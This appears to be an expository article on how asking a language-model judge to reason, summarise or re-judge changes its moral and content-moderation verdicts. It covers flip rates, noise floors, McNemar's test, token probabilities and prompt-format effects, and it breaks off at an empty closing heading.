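# How judging a text in stages changes a language model's moral and content verdicts

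## What a staged judgement is and how a changed verdict is counted

An LLM judge is a large language model that labels or scores texts. A platform may use one to decide whether a post is hateful or breaks a house rule, and a researcher may ask one who is at fault in a quarrel described online. The model can give a verdict at once, or it can be prompted to reason about the text, summarise it or list what matters in it before judging or judging again. A verdict that follows one or more such steps is a staged judgement. Comparing it with the verdict the same model gives at once raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the verdict changed, whether it became more accurate, and whether the written steps produced it.

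### Direct and staged verdicts

A direct verdict is a label or score with no written reasoning before it. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, made the same distinction for question answering. A direct answer contains only the answer, while a chain of thought is longer and includes other text. They also checked how early the answer appeared in the output, because models told to answer immediately do not always do so. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, defined a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps in ordinary language that lead to the final output.

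The order of reasons and verdict matters because a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends only on the prompt and on what the model has already written. Reasons that come after a verdict cannot have shaped it, so a verdict followed by an explanation is still a direct verdict. Wei and colleagues tested this order on maths word problems and found that reasoning placed after the answer did about as well as no reasoning.

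Many providers now sell a thinking mode, a setting that makes the same model reason before it answers without being instructed to. Some models offer no way to turn this reasoning off, which complicates the comparison between staged and direct verdicts. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) used the lowest reasoning effort available for such models. The resulting answers are close to direct verdicts but not strictly direct.

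Wei and colleagues expected step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, to help because it lets a model split a problem into parts and spend more computation on problems that need more steps. Sprague and colleagues later pooled 110 papers and found that it raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, the average score was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without.

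### One text through every stage

Take a short text, invented for illustration:

> Last month my colleague Joanne sent a client an invoice for the wrong amount. She told me about it and I promised to keep quiet. On Tuesday our manager asked me why the client had paid too little, and I told him that Joanne had made the mistake. Now she won't speak to me. Was I wrong?

Suppose the judge must choose among five labels: narrator at fault, other person at fault, everyone at fault, no one at fault, or no verdict. These labels follow *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), which adapted its scheme from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers comment on who behaved badly. Both the text and the replies in the table are invented.

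| Stage | What the prompt asks | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct verdict) | Who is at fault? Give one label only. | Narrator at fault |
| Reason | Think the case through, then give one label. | A paragraph that sets the promise against the manager's direct question, then: no one at fault |
| Summarise | Restate what happened without judging it. | An employee told a manager, who had asked, about a colleague's billing error after promising her not to. |
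| List | Name each fact that bears on blame and mark which way it points. | Broken promise: against the narrator. Manager asked directly: for. Client's account needed correcting: for. |
| Combine | Apply a fixed rule: if most marks favour the narrator, no one is at fault. | No one at fault |
| Judge again | The earlier verdict was "narrator at fault". Does it stand? | Everyone at fault |

Each entry in the list is called an item, and the rule that combines the items into one verdict is called an aggregation rule. A holistic judgement is a single verdict on the whole text, with no parts judged separately. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) places holistic judgement at one end of a scale and a checklist of yes-or-no questions at the other. Content judgements can go through the same stages. If a moderator asked whether this same text breaks a forum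 rule against accusing a named person of misconduct, the list would hold possible violations instead of moral facts.

A model normally reasons and gives its verdict in response to one prompt. That prompt can also ask for a summary or a list, or each step can have a separate call. *Prompt Chaining or Stepwise Prompt?* (2024) compares these two arrangements for drafting, criticising and refining a summary. A stepwise prompt requests all the steps in one reply, while prompt chaining gives each step its own call and passes the earlier output along. The choice can affect results. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), where models answered multiple-choice questions with heavy penalties for mistakes, stepwise prompts generally did worse than chained calls. Judging a text is a different task, but there is reason to expect some difference there too, because a model given a single prompt can see the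 final question while it writes the summary and can slant the summary towards a verdict.

Some designs require separate model calls. If the verdict is to rest on the summary alone, a second call must receive the summary without the original text. Judging items independently takes one call per item, because in a single reply the earlier marks can influence the later ones. An aggregation rule needs no model, since a line of code can apply it. A model can give a verdict and review it in the same reply, but then it writes the first verdict after being told about the review, so recording a first verdict without that influence takes a separate call. The direct verdict used for comparison also needs its own call, whichever stage is being tested.

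### The measures

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match a reference label, meaning the answer that researchers treat as correct. It misleads when one label is rare. If 100 of 1,000 posts are hateful and a judge answers "not hateful" every time, the judge is 90% accurate and useless. F1 exposes the problem. For a given label, precision $P$ is the share of the judge's uses of the label that are right, recall $R$ is the share of the texts deserving the label that the judge finds, and

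$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The judge that never labels a text "hateful" has an F1 score of 0 on that label and 0.95 on "not hateful". Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores, here 0.47, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of texts on which two sets of labels agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each set kept its own mix of labels but assigned them at random. For the same useless judge both shares are 0.9, and kappa is 0. The measure works between a judge and a reference, between direct and staged verdicts, or between two people. It also depends on how finely the labels divide the cases. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people sort 100 free-form model replies, with the ambiguous ones over-represented, into the five fault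 labels, they agreed on 66.1% of them (κ = 0.57). On the coarser question of whether a reply blamed the narrator, agreement was 88.7% (κ = 0.76).

The flip rate is the share of texts whose verdict differs between two ways of asking. It needs no reference label, but part of it is always noise. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts on different runs. The noise floor is the share of verdicts that change when the identical prompt is run again. van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave 2,939 real dilemmas from the forum to four models released in 2024 and early 2025, three times each. GPT-4.1 failed to give the same verdict all three times on 3.9% of the dilemmas, and DeepSeek V3 on 13.4%. A flip rate of 10% would therefore be striking for GPT-4.1 but fairly ordinary for DeepSeek V3. These figures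 somewhat overstate the noise floor for a comparison of two runs, because when verdicts vary between only two labels, three runs are one and a half times as likely to include a disagreement as two runs are.

Normalised entropy describes how widely the verdicts on one text spread over repeated runs. With $K$ possible labels and $p_k$ the share of runs that returned label $k$,

$$NE = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k .$$

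Normalised entropy is 0 when every run agrees and 1 when the runs divide evenly over all the labels. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used five labels and 15 runs per text. If 12 of 15 runs on the invoice text returned "narrator at fault" and 3 returned "no one at fault", normalised entropy would be 0.31. An even split between two of the five labels gives only 0.43, so a middling value can mean that the runs are split almost evenly between two verdicts. The averages in their sample of 200 dilemmas ranged from 0.043 for GPT-4.1 to 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. A text has about the second value when one run in 15 differs from the rest.

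### A thousand texts and a hundred flips

Suppose a model judges 1,000 texts directly and then in stages, with two possible labels, and is right 80% of the time in both conditions. Nothing in the two accuracy figures rules out the following:

| | Staged verdict right | Staged verdict wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict right | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Direct verdict wrong | 50 | 150 | 200 |
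| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

One hundred verdicts flipped, a flip rate of 10%, and accuracy did not move. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has handy names for the two kinds of flip, fixes ($f$) and breaks ($b$), and writes the change in accuracy over $N$ cases as

$$\Delta Acc = \frac{f-b}{N}.$$

With two labels, the flip rate is $(f+b)/N$, while the change in accuracy depends on the difference between $f$ and $b$. A flip rate of 10% is therefore consistent with accuracy rising by up to ten percentage points, falling by up to ten, or not changing.

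Cancellation on this scale does occur. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared language models with compressed versions of the same models. Accuracy stayed within about two points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Zhang and colleagues put long strings of nonsense words in front of benchmark questions. GPT-5.5's accuracy on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, rose by 0.6 points, but its success rate on each question moved up or down by an average of 4.9 points, after a correction for noise. A model's initial uncertainty about a question modestly predicted how far its success rate would move, but predicted almost nothing about the direction. Both experiments used questions with known answers and neither added a judging stage, so they show only that a steady average can hide many changes.

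Noise alone produces equal numbers of fixes and breaks on average. If the same prompt runs twice, either run could have come first, so the two counts must balance on average whatever the accuracy is. Even when they balance, wrong verdicts can be much more likely to flip than right ones. In the table, 50 of the 200 wrong direct verdicts flipped (25%), but only 50 of the 800 right ones did (about 6%). Dutta and colleagues also found that wrong answers changed roughly twice as often as right ones, or more, because the model's preference for its top answer over the runner-up tends to be weaker when that answer is wrong. A low flip rate does not show that the verdicts are accurate because, as *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) points out, an item that keeps the same wrong answer never flips.

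To decide whether a gain is more than luck, researchers use a paired test, since the same texts went through both procedures. McNemar's test is the usual one for right-or-wrong outcomes. If the stages make no difference to accuracy, each flip is as likely to be a break as a fix, and the test asks how far the flips depart from an even split:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(f-b)^2}{f+b}.$$

The 900 texts on which the verdicts agree don't affect the statistic, because a text that both procedures get right, or both get wrong, adds nothing to the difference between them. With 50 fixes and 50 breaks the statistic is 0. With 60 and 40, staged accuracy is 82% and the statistic is 4.0, just past the conventional 5% threshold of 3.84. With 70 and 30 it is 16, which chance would rarely produce. The 60 and 40 result depends on which test is used, because an exact calculation from the coin-toss probabilities gives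 p = 0.057, which misses the 5% threshold. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports the same problem in a real comparison of two models, where p is 0.049 by the approximate test and 0.054 by the exact one.

Ignoring the pairing wastes information. With 100 flips in paired data, a gap of about 2 points is enough to pass the threshold. If the two accuracies came from separate sets of 1,000 texts, the gap would have to reach about 3.5 points to pass the same threshold. Kotawala found that, across 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard, the unpaired formula typically required about 2.15 times as many test items as the paired one.

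When there are more than two labels, a verdict can also flip from one wrong label to another. Dutta and colleagues don't count these flips, but note that including them would raise their count by another 20 to 40% on multiple-choice tasks. van Nuenen and Sachdeva count any change of label. The two papers' flip rates therefore measure different quantities and aren't comparable without an adjustment.

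### What "correct" can mean

A changed verdict counts as a fix or a break only by comparison with a reference label. In many moral datasets, that label is the majority verdict of a crowd. Commenters on r/AmItheAsshole might well blame the narrator of the invoice text for breaking a promise, and a judge that answered "no one at fault" would then be counted as wrong. A majority label is the same whether 51% or 95% of the crowd agreed, and it reflects the views of that particular crowd. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn of demographic and cultural skew in Reddit data.

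A written policy is another standard. If the employer's code obliges staff to report billing errors, the narrator did what the code required, and a judge that applies the code has no reason to weigh the promise. People can still disagree about how the policy applies to cases its drafters did not foresee. An expert, such as a lawyer or an experienced moderator, can settle some of those cases, but a second expert may settle them differently. It therefore helps to know how much the experts agree with each other before scoring a model against their labels.

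There may be no agreed answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva take this position for moral judgement in general, arguing that correctness is undefined, so nobody can dismiss a changed verdict as random variation around a true value. Without correct answers, accuracy and F1 can't be calculated, but the flip rate, the noise floor and normalised entropy can. McNemar's test can also be used if it compares the labels themselves instead of whether they are correct. If 80 of 100 flips go from "at fault" to "not at fault" and 20 go the other way, the statistic is 36, which shows that the stages made the judge more lenient but not whether it should be.

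The choice of reference can decide the result. With two labels, a flip that counts as a fix under the crowd's verdict counts as a break under a policy that assigns the opposite label, so the 50 fixes and 50 breaks in the example could become 70 and 30 without any change in what the model wrote. The wording of the prompt matters too. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini's agreement with human labels on the same set of answers rose sharply when the prompt asked about factual correctness instead of a different criterion. A staged prompt is usually longer than a direct one and spells out more of what the judge should look for. When it scores higher, the stages may have improved the judgement, or the extra wording may have brought the question closer to the one the human labellers answered.

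## The first verdict, its probability and what reasoning does to its spread

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks the one the user sees. When a direct verdict is a single token such as "2" or "B", those probabilities show how close the model came to answering differently, which the label alone does not show.

### Reading a verdict from the answer token

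Suppose a moderator asks a model to rate two invented posts for harm, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severe), with no reasoning first. The five possible answers have these probabilities:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Post B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

The mode is the most likely score, and a model running at temperature 0 always prints it. The mean weights each score $k$ by its probability $p_k$:

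$$\mu = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k .$$

If the platform uses the mode as each post's score and reviews every post that scores 3 or more, it reviews neither post. But the model assigns a 55% probability to a score of 3 or above for post A, and 10% for post B. The standard deviation, which measures spread around the mean, is 1.09 for post A and 0.60 for post B.

The same probabilities determine how much a direct verdict varies from sampling alone. At temperature 1 the model samples its answer in proportion to them, so two runs on the same post give different verdicts with probability $1-\sum p_k^2$, which is 72.5% for post A and 54% for post B. At temperature 0 both posts get a 2 on every run, so the verdicts don't show this difference.

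A mean only makes sense on an ordered scale. The five fault labels used for the invoice text have no average, although one can add up the probabilities of the labels that blame the narrator. With two labels, the mean and the mode lead to the same verdict, because the probability of "hateful" exceeds 0.5 exactly when "hateful" is the likelier answer. The probability is still useful for ranking posts or setting a stricter threshold. A mean can also mislead when reported alone. If the model puts half its probability on 1 and half on 5, the mean is 3, even though the model gives 3 no probability.

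Extracting the probabilities takes some care. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, looked for a fixed phrase such as "Rating A:" and read the token after it. Where the prompt set no such format, they used the last position at which the possible scores together held more than half the probability. OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens, which on a scale from 1 to 99 left out about a tenth of the probability in GPT-4o's direct scores. The model's preference for certain numbers also affects the result. In one test on that scale, GPT-4o gave multiples of five an average probability of 0.036 and the numbers next to them only 0.002, a difference that has little to do with the quality of the text.

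### The mean, the mode and a chain of thought

Wang and colleagues compared these readings on a task where a judge decides which of two chatbot replies is better. They used three designs. In pointwise scoring, the judge scored each reply from 1 to 9 in a separate prompt. In pairwise scoring, it scored both replies in one prompt, and in pairwise ranking, it named the better one. They ran each pairwise prompt twice, once with each reply first, and combined the results.

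The judges were GPT-4o and three much smaller models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which was trained for evaluation. The test material came from RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and from the 1,132 MT-Bench comparisons on which all human judges agreed. A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point.

The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases. Each case was one judge using one design on one test set, with or without a chain of thought (there were five test sets, counting RewardBench's four parts separately). Most of the advantage came from ties. When GPT-4o scored replies directly, both replies had the same mode in 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean was still 72% accurate on those pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B, the modes tied on 35% of pairs, and the mean was 69% accurate on them. Where the modes did not tie,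 the mean and the mode were about equally accurate. The result is therefore good evidence for using the mean to rank texts or catch borderline ones. It is much less useful to a moderator who needs a yes or a no on a single post, because there is no tie to break.

Wang and colleagues also tried a cautious method that lowers each reply's mean score by a measure of how far its probabilities extend towards bad scores. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's pointwise accuracy on RewardBench from 79.3% to 79.9%. A moderator could similarly raise the harm score of a post like A based on how far its probabilities extend towards high harm scores.

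The chain of thought was a short explanation that the prompt requested before the score. For the two scoring designs, direct judging beat it in 30 of 40 cases when Wang and colleagues used the mean. These are the pointwise accuracies on RewardBench, in percent:

| Judge | Mode, direct | Mode, chain of thought | Mean, direct | Mean, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 85.1 | 88.0 | 87.4 |
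| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 69.6 | 79.3 | 72.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7 | 60.4 | 72.1 | 63.8 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0 | 64.3 | 75.2 | 64.6 |

The explanation harms almost only the small models, and the harm is much larger when the mean is used, as one would expect if the explanation destroys information that only the mean captures. The pattern is less consistent on RewardBench's safety questions, the part closest to content moderation. There, direct pointwise judging with the mean was about 8 points better for Llama-3.1-8B and 11 points better for Prometheus, but very slightly worse for GPT-4o and Mistral.

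In pairwise ranking, by contrast, the chain of thought helped every judge except GPT-4o on RewardBench, sometimes by a large margin. Without it, Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues think a small model comparing two long replies needs the intermediate text more than it needs an intact spread of probabilities.

Wang and colleagues tried only one reasoning prompt per design, and their judges wrote brief explanations on request instead of the long reasoning that newer models are trained to produce. On the same benchmark, RewardBench, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that small Qwen 3 models were clearly more accurate with their thinking mode on. The two results can both be right, because RewardBench includes mathematics and code, where a judge can check an answer by working through it, and the Qwen models were trained to do so. Wang and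 colleagues show only that a short explanation before a score can do more harm than good, especially if the score is then read from the token probabilities.

### Where the uncertainty goes

The final token depends on everything the model has already written, so a chain of thought $c$ changes the probability of a label $y$ for the text $x$ from $P(y \mid x)$ to $P(y \mid x, c)$. If the chain on the invoice text ends "so breaking the promise was wrong", the label "narrator at fault" is almost certain to follow, because any other label would contradict that sentence. On another run, the model might have written a different chain that made "no one at fault" just as certain.

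Wang and colleagues found that the spread of judgements was smaller with a chain of thought in every combination they reported for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. With scores rescaled from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's pointwise judgements on RewardBench was 0.103 without a chain of thought and 0.039 with one. In pairwise ranking, it fell from 0.065 to 0.002.

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an earlier example from chatbot training, in which one model labels pairs of replies by harmfulness, following a written principle, and those labels help train another model. When the labelling model didn't use a chain of thought, the researchers used its probabilities directly as training targets, which worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. When it did, the chain of thought usually stated which reply was better, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and badly calibrated,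 meaning they didn't match how often the labels were right. Models trained on these probabilities learned to give more extreme responses.

The researchers addressed this by clamping the probabilities, moving any value outside a fixed range to the nearest edge. A range of 20% to 80% improved results slightly and 40% to 60% improved them further, so they chose the narrower range. Clamping limits the damage from false certainty but does not restore the lost information. For example, if reasoning produces a probability of 98% for both a reply pair with an obvious answer and one with a doubtful answer, clamping changes both to 60%.

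### Sampling several chains

*Constitutional AI* also points to the alternative, which is to sample several chains for each label. The arithmetic shows what this can recover. Suppose that a model reasons about a post that might be a joke or a threat. In 60% of its chains it treats the post as a joke and then gives a harm score of 2 with probability 0.95 and 3 with probability 0.05. In the other 40% it treats the post as a threat and gives 4 with probability 0.95 and 3 with probability 0.05. The total variance of the score $Y$ splits into two parts:

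$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid c)]}_{\text{within a chain}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid c])}_{\text{between chains}} .$$

The variance is 0.0475 within any one chain and $0.6 \times 0.4 \times (3.95-2.05)^2 = 0.866$ between chains. Reading the token probabilities after a single chain therefore captures about 5% of the total variance and would make the verdict look settled. Sampling many chains also reveals the variance between them.

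Sampling repeated chains recovers only part of the spread. With ten chains, an estimate of that 40% share has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and if only one chain in ten would favour the minority reading, ten samples miss it 35% of the time. The chains may also share a slant that the direct verdict lacks, and sampling more of them would then measure the spread of the staged verdict accurately but not that of the direct one. Majority voting discards the spread again because it uses repeated chains to pick a single answer. Wang and colleagues did not test combining many chains, so their experiment does not show how much of the lost spread this would recover.

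Sampling also takes a lot of computation. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) instead trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to estimate how likely its verdict is to be right. The probe's estimates were substantially better calibrated than those from asking the judge to state its confidence or from generating several answers, and they needed roughly a tenth of the computation. The probe requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services seldom provide.

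### A model's uncertainty and people's disagreement

The spread of a model's probabilities would be especially useful if it showed which texts people disagree about, but the connection is weak. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.24 between the spread of GPT-4o's direct pointwise scores on MT-Bench and the disagreement among human judges. After a chain of thought, the spread was smaller but the correlation was similar, at 0.21.

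The two quantities differ, since a model can be certain, and correct, about the majority label and still misjudge how many people dissent. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested how well models estimate that dissent. They used posts from the Gab Hate Corpus, comments labelled for emotion, and pairs of chatbot replies rated for helpfulness, each labelled by several people. For each text, they measured the gap $|p-\hat p|$ between the share $p$ of annotators who chose the positive label and the model's estimate $\hat p$, then averaged the gaps. They also checked whether the model predicted the most disagreement for the texts on which annotators disagreed most.

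They obtained $\hat p$ in two ways, by asking the model to state the proportion or by asking ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. Across 120 set-ups, stating the proportion gave the smaller gap in 92.5% of comparisons on randomly chosen texts and 98.3% on contested ones. Counting samples was usually better at finding the majority label. These results fit the question asked in each sample. A model that predicts a 60:40 split should name the majority label all ten times, so counting its answers would give an estimate of zero dissent.

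Ni and colleagues also compared three kinds of reasoning, using models from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. They tested conventional chat models with and without a chain of thought, and DeepSeek-R1 models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. On contested texts, the R1 models came closer to the human split than the conventional ones in only 18% of comparisons, and making them reason for longer rarely helped. But prompting the conventional models for a chain of thought brought them closer in 70% of comparisons.

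For hate speech the picture depends on the posts. These are the average gaps over all model sizes, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Gab posts | Direct | Chain of thought | R1 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chosen at random | 0.229 | 0.203 | 0.177 |
| 200 contested | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |

R1 models were the best of the three on ordinary posts but lost that lead on contested ones, where none did well. Annotators split somewhere between 2:1 and evenly on every contested post, so always answering 50% would have been off by at most 17 percentage points.

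Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which an R1 model and its conventional counterpart disagreed. The R1 model's responses usually focused on the annotation guideline and treated it as if everyone would apply it the same way. The conventional model's responses more often took annotators' different backgrounds into account. The sample is small, but it suggests a drawback of training on problems with one right answer.

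Chain-of-thought reasoning thus narrowed the spread of probabilities in Wang and colleagues' study but improved the estimate of disagreement in Ni and colleagues' study. The two studies measured uncertainty in different places. Wang and colleagues measured it in the final token's probabilities, after the reasoning had taken a side. In the better of Ni and colleagues' two methods, the model wrote its estimate of disagreement as a number, and a model can reason towards "about 40% would object" without taking either side.

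### Reasoning that leads back to the same labels

Reasoning could change a verdict by bringing in evidence that a model doesn't use when it answers directly. Chochlakis, Maruthu Pandiyan and colleagues (2024) tested this with worked examples in *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*. They gave six models, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini, short texts to label either for emotion or for moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. The prompt contained up to 15 sample texts with their correct labels and an expert's reasoning. A model that used this evidence should have labelled texts more like the annotators who labelled the samples.

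For comparison, the researchers built prompts that shuffled the sample texts, labels and reasoning independently, so that the examples carried no information about how to label a text. The answers to these prompts approximate the model's prior, the labels it would give regardless of the examples. For the larger models, the answers to the unshuffled prompt were closer to these prior answers than to the human labels. Chain of thought improved accuracy little or not at all, except in the smallest model on the emotion task.

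Any model will resemble itself to some extent, but the result isn't automatic, because the less capable models did not show this pattern. The reasoning itself showed no sign of a problem. Experts rated 99% of GPT-4o mini's reasoning chains on the moral texts as reasonable, and 81% when the examples were shuffled. Finding out whether such a model had settled its verdict before it wrote the reasons would require different tests.

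The study is best read as history, since it used only 100 texts per task and its models have long been superseded. Later work by Ni and colleagues, which includes the same emotion dataset, found more mixed results. Five worked examples brought the models closer to the human split in 80% of comparisons on random Gab posts, but moved them further away in every comparison on chatbot helpfulness. The examples clearly affected those models' answers. Ni and colleagues did not repeat the 2024 test, though, because they had no shuffled prompts and asked for a proportion instead of a set of labels.

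### How much of the first verdict is format

Labels, option order and wording can also determine a direct verdict. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) gave several open models 50,000 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They asked for one-word answers, then changed the prompt without changing the dilemma. The table shows the percentage of choices that changed from the original prompt, except in the last row, which shows the percentage that stayed the same across all the prompts.

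| Change | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)" and "(B)" replace "Case 1" and "Case 2" | 53 | 38 | 36 | 20 |
| The two labels swap, the scenarios stay in place | 65 | 10 | 39 | 37 |
| The two scenarios swap, the labels stay in place | 52 | 78 | 43 | 19 |
| "Better for you" replaces "better for autonomous driving" | 14 | 11 | 36 | 14 |
| Same choice under all 16 prompts | 0 | under 1 | 1 | 13 |

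The models ran at temperature 0.6, so part of each figure is noise, but noise alone can't explain Mistral's 78%, since random guessing between two options would give 50%. A preference for one position fits better than Oh and Demberg's explanation, a preference for one label, because swapping only the labels changed just 10% of the choices.

Such a preference can be mistaken for a moral one. Oh and Demberg reran a 2024 study by Kazuhiro Takemoto that had inferred models' values from these dilemmas. They found that its scenario generator placed some groups in the first option about three times as often as in the second. With the "(A)" and "(B)" labels, Llama-2-7B almost always answered "(B)" or gave no usable answer, yet the analysis still returned strong preferences about whom to save. After Oh and Demberg balanced the options, several models showed no clear preference on many of the attributes.

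Oh and Demberg checked that the models could follow the task by adding cases in which one option killed people and the other killed no one. Llama-3.1-70B chose correctly 99% of the time on average with "Case" labels and 94% with letters. Format therefore mattered most where the options were close. A small effect of wording on the probabilities behind a verdict would produce this pattern, because it can reverse a 52:48 split but not a 99:1 split. Oh and Demberg conclude that these models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas. Their data also fit a milder reading, in which a model has hardly any preference between the two groups and the format decides the answer. Llama-3.1-70B was most consistent when the choice was between more and fewer lives, or between people and pets.

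Reasoning first doesn't reliably remove these effects. When GPT-4o scored pairs of replies from RewardBench, Wang and colleagues found that the average squared difference between its judgements in the two presentation orders was 0.031 without a chain of thought and 0.057 with one. A chain of thought can turn a slight preference for the first reply into a firm verdict for it. Averaging the probabilities from both orders before choosing a winner raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% for Llama-3.1-8B with a chain of thought and the option of declaring a tie, because opposite verdicts no longer automatically cancelled out.

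An experiment that compares direct and staged verdicts needs to use the same labels and option order in both conditions, or average over several versions of each in both. If the staged prompt also relabels the options, the flip rate will include changes caused by the new labels as well as those caused by the stages.

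## Reasoning before the verdict in moral cases

The simplest way to stage a moral judgement is to ask for the explanation before the label. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried this on their Reddit dilemmas with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, none of which was set to reason on its own. A second way is to keep the prompt unchanged and turn on a provider's thinking mode. Studies of the two methods have found very different rates of verdicts flipping.

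### Verdict first or explanation first

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used two main prompts. Both gave the model the dilemma and five fault labels, and asked for a one-paragraph explanation. The verdict-first prompt asked for the label before the explanation, so its label is a direct verdict. The explanation-first prompt reversed the order. They also tried a version that kept the verdict first but moved the instructions into the system message, which developers use for standing instructions.

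The table gives the percentage of verdicts on 100 unedited dilemmas that differed from the verdict-first ones. The first column shows how often three identical verdict-first runs did not all give the same verdict.

| Model | Noise floor | Explanation first | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 21 | 39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 13 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 27 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8 | 30 | 21 |
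| All four | 8.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 |

Putting the explanation first changed more than a fifth of the verdicts. But moving the instructions changed almost as many, and that version asked for no reasoning before the label. For GPT-4.1 it changed nearly twice as many. A flip rate of 22.8% is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning itself changed the verdicts, because these models react about as strongly to a rearranged prompt. (The wording of the instructions also changed slightly when they moved, which may account for some of the flips.)

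Putting the explanation before the verdict lowered the share of verdicts that blamed one side only from 71.0% to 67.2%, and more verdicts blamed everyone or no one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that these shared verdicts rose from 15.2% to 20.5%. Those figures don't fit the one-sided shares, since together they would leave about 12% of explanation-first replies without a verdict when the true share was 0.2%, but both pairs show a shift away from one-sided blame. Moving the instructions had the opposite effect and raised one-sided blame to 78.8%, although the two changes flipped equal numbers of verdicts. Describing both people's conduct first may make it harder to blame only one of them, but the experiment did not test this.

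Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also sent the bare dilemma with no instructions and had another model sort the free-form replies into the five labels. This changed 55% of verdicts, and the share that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Some of that change comes from the sorting. In a check on 59 replies, the sorting model agreed with one human rater on 47.5% and with the other on 55.9%, while the two humans agreed with each other on 67.8%.

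### Edits to the story

For comparison, van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the verdict-first order and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 11 edited versions of each dilemma. Two people checked 100 of these versions and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict.

Surface edits, such as a changed detail or an added remark about the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as rerunning the prompt. Persuasive sentences flipped 10.8%. Retelling the story in the first person without the forum's slang flipped 21.3%, and retelling it in the third person flipped 27.3%. The retold versions also had a reworded question and new labels, such as "Main_At_Fault" in place of the forum's acronyms. New labels alone changed many choices in Oh and Demberg's experiment, so the change of narrator may not explain all of the 27.3%.

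In one dilemma, a man questions his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious, and asks whether he was wrong. Three of the four models answered that no one was at fault. When the closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Across all the dilemmas, such self-justifying sentences raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. A sentence reporting that other people thought the narrator was wrong raised it by 4.3 points.

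The models' uncertainty before any edit helps predict which verdicts will flip. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each dilemma 15 times, used the first run as the reference verdict and calculated normalised entropy from the other 14. At an entropy of about 0.05, where the runs nearly always agree, the edits flipped an estimated 15% to 25% of verdicts, depending on the model. At 0.4, close to an even split between two labels, they flipped 35% to 55%. The correlation between entropy and flips is moderate, ranging from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3 in the detailed results, though the abstract gives a range of 0.37 to 0.71.

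### How much of the change is noise

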